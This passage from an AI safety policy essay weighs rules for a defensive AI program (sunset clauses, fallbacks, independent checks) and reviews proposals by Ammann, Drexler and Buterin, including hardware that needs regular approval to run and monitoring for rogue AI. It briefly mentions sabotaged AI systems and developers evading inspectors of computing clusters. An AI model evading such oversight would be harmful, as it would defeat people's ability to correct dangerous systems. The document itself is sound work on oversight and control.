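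Sunset clauses seem to have closed minor agencies more often than major ones. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. A 1982 survey by the campaign group Common Cause found that states had closed nearly one in five of the agencies they reviewed and changed about a third. But many of the closed agencies were small, and about a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took so much work.

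A sunset clause can also end protection that nearly everyone wants. In July 2023 the US government lost its authority to inspect anti-terrorism security at high-risk chemical plants. The House of Representatives had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate didn't pass the extension in time. An AI defense could be lost in the same way. If its approval expires, returning to an older defense would be safer than having none. The strictest expiry dates should apply to powers that officials could abuse, such as the power to use force.

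That only works if the older defense still runs and people remember how to use it. Practicing with it one working day in twenty would slow the program by about 5 percent, or two months. They should keep the practice dates secret, or an attacker could wait for one. The colonoscopy studies leave some doubt about whether so little practice would be enough.

Independent checks, each using a different method, might add a month to each of the three stages. One team could try to prove that a defense works, a second could attack it, and a third could inspect it after installation.

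The last rule is to require extra proof before any irreversible step. For the physical security systems, this could be a six-month trial at one site, with observers from rival countries. The trial would fit into the seven-month wait before step 5, so it needn't add time. For software flaws, it could mean checking before publication that most users will be able to install the patch. That might take days or weeks, and attackers could find the flaw in the meantime.

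| Rule | Added time in the example | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for errors to show | 14 months | Errors that only an attack reveals |
| Make approvals expire | None, if separate staff do the reviews | Problems in approvals that people renew out of habit |
| Keep a fallback working | 2 months | Threats that have outgrown the fallback |
| Check independently | 3 months | Errors that every method overlooks |
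| Demand extra proof before irreversible steps | None for step 5, days or weeks for each published flaw | Effects that appear only at full scale |

Not counting delays in publishing flaws, the rules add 19 months, so the program takes about four years and seven months. Whether the rules are worthwhile depends on how dangerous the extra months are. Suppose the program would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake without the rules, and that the yearly risk of a catastrophe falls steadily to zero by the end. If that yearly risk starts at 4 percent, the rules are worth having if they raise the chance of avoiding a fatal mistake to at least 83 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, they have to raise that chance to about 94 percent. In that case, people would probably do better to drop some of the waiting and keep the rules that add less delay.

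### Recent proposals for a gradual path

The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann published a sketch of a gradual path in 2026, written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. She wants to avoid both a world that one group or AI dominates and a world in which competition slowly destroys whatever people value. She proposes that people and AI systems form coalitions that benefit every member. AI would make it easier to find partners, negotiate agreements and check that everyone keeps them. The coalitions could then pay for defenses such as verified software and DNA screening.

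Ammann describes a series of investments, each of which makes the next one easier, instead of a single decisive move. Many of them would be useful by themselves, which partly answers whether the world is safer if the program stops early. She also discusses what could go wrong, including AI systems that misunderstand their tasks or have been sabotaged. But she doesn't say how long the mistakes would take to show up or how people would undo them. If each investment makes the next one possible, removing an early one may damage everything built on it.

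She says her proposal assumes that AI will improve fairly gradually for at least several more years and that nobody will have a decisive advantage over everyone else. She also guesses that defense is easier than attack, and argues that people should act on that guess even if they aren't sure, because otherwise there may be little they can do. That reason is doubtful because, as one commenter on her proposal pointed out, people could still agree not to build the most dangerous technology if attack turned out to be much easier. Money spent on a losing defense might have been better spent on reaching that agreement.

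In his recent essays, Drexler writes more about how to keep rival governments from wrecking a program. In his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he argued in May 2025 that the uncertainties of an AI arms race make cooperation a safer basis for security than trying to win. In another essay that month, he suggested using strategic pressure to overcome obstacles to mutually beneficial agreements. If this worked, a half-finished defense would be less likely to provoke an attack, which helps with the fourth question. His earlier idea of plans that include their own revision partly answers the third. But he writes much less in these essays about how a world full of very capable AI might go wrong, or how soon anyone would notice.

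One of his arguments makes the second question harder. In January 2025 he predicted that AI would often get around obstacles by progressing through new channels. If so, a signpost based on the expected channel might not reveal the change. For instance, inspectors might watch the largest computing clusters while developers learned to build dangerous AI on small ones.

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration, as an alternative both to slowing technology down and to speeding all of it up. He argues that people should speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, better ventilation against airborne disease and tools for checking information. He prefers defenses that don't put one government or company in charge. His approach is probably the best answer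 of the three to the fourth question, because a building with clean air protects the people inside even if nobody else installs the same equipment. But decentralization also makes correction harder in one way, because nobody can withdraw a faulty defense for everyone once millions of people have installed it.

In January 2025 Buterin added an emergency measure in case the defenses weren't ready in time and legal liability for AI developers wasn't enough. Governments could prepare to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops working unless several international bodies approve its use every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to favor one country.

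This is an approval that expires unless renewed, applied to AI hardware. It partly answers the question about undoing mistakes, because people could stop a dangerous development without destroying any chips and restart it later. The defenses need an exception or a fallback, because a missed approval would also switch off the service that watches for rogue AI if it ran on the same hardware.
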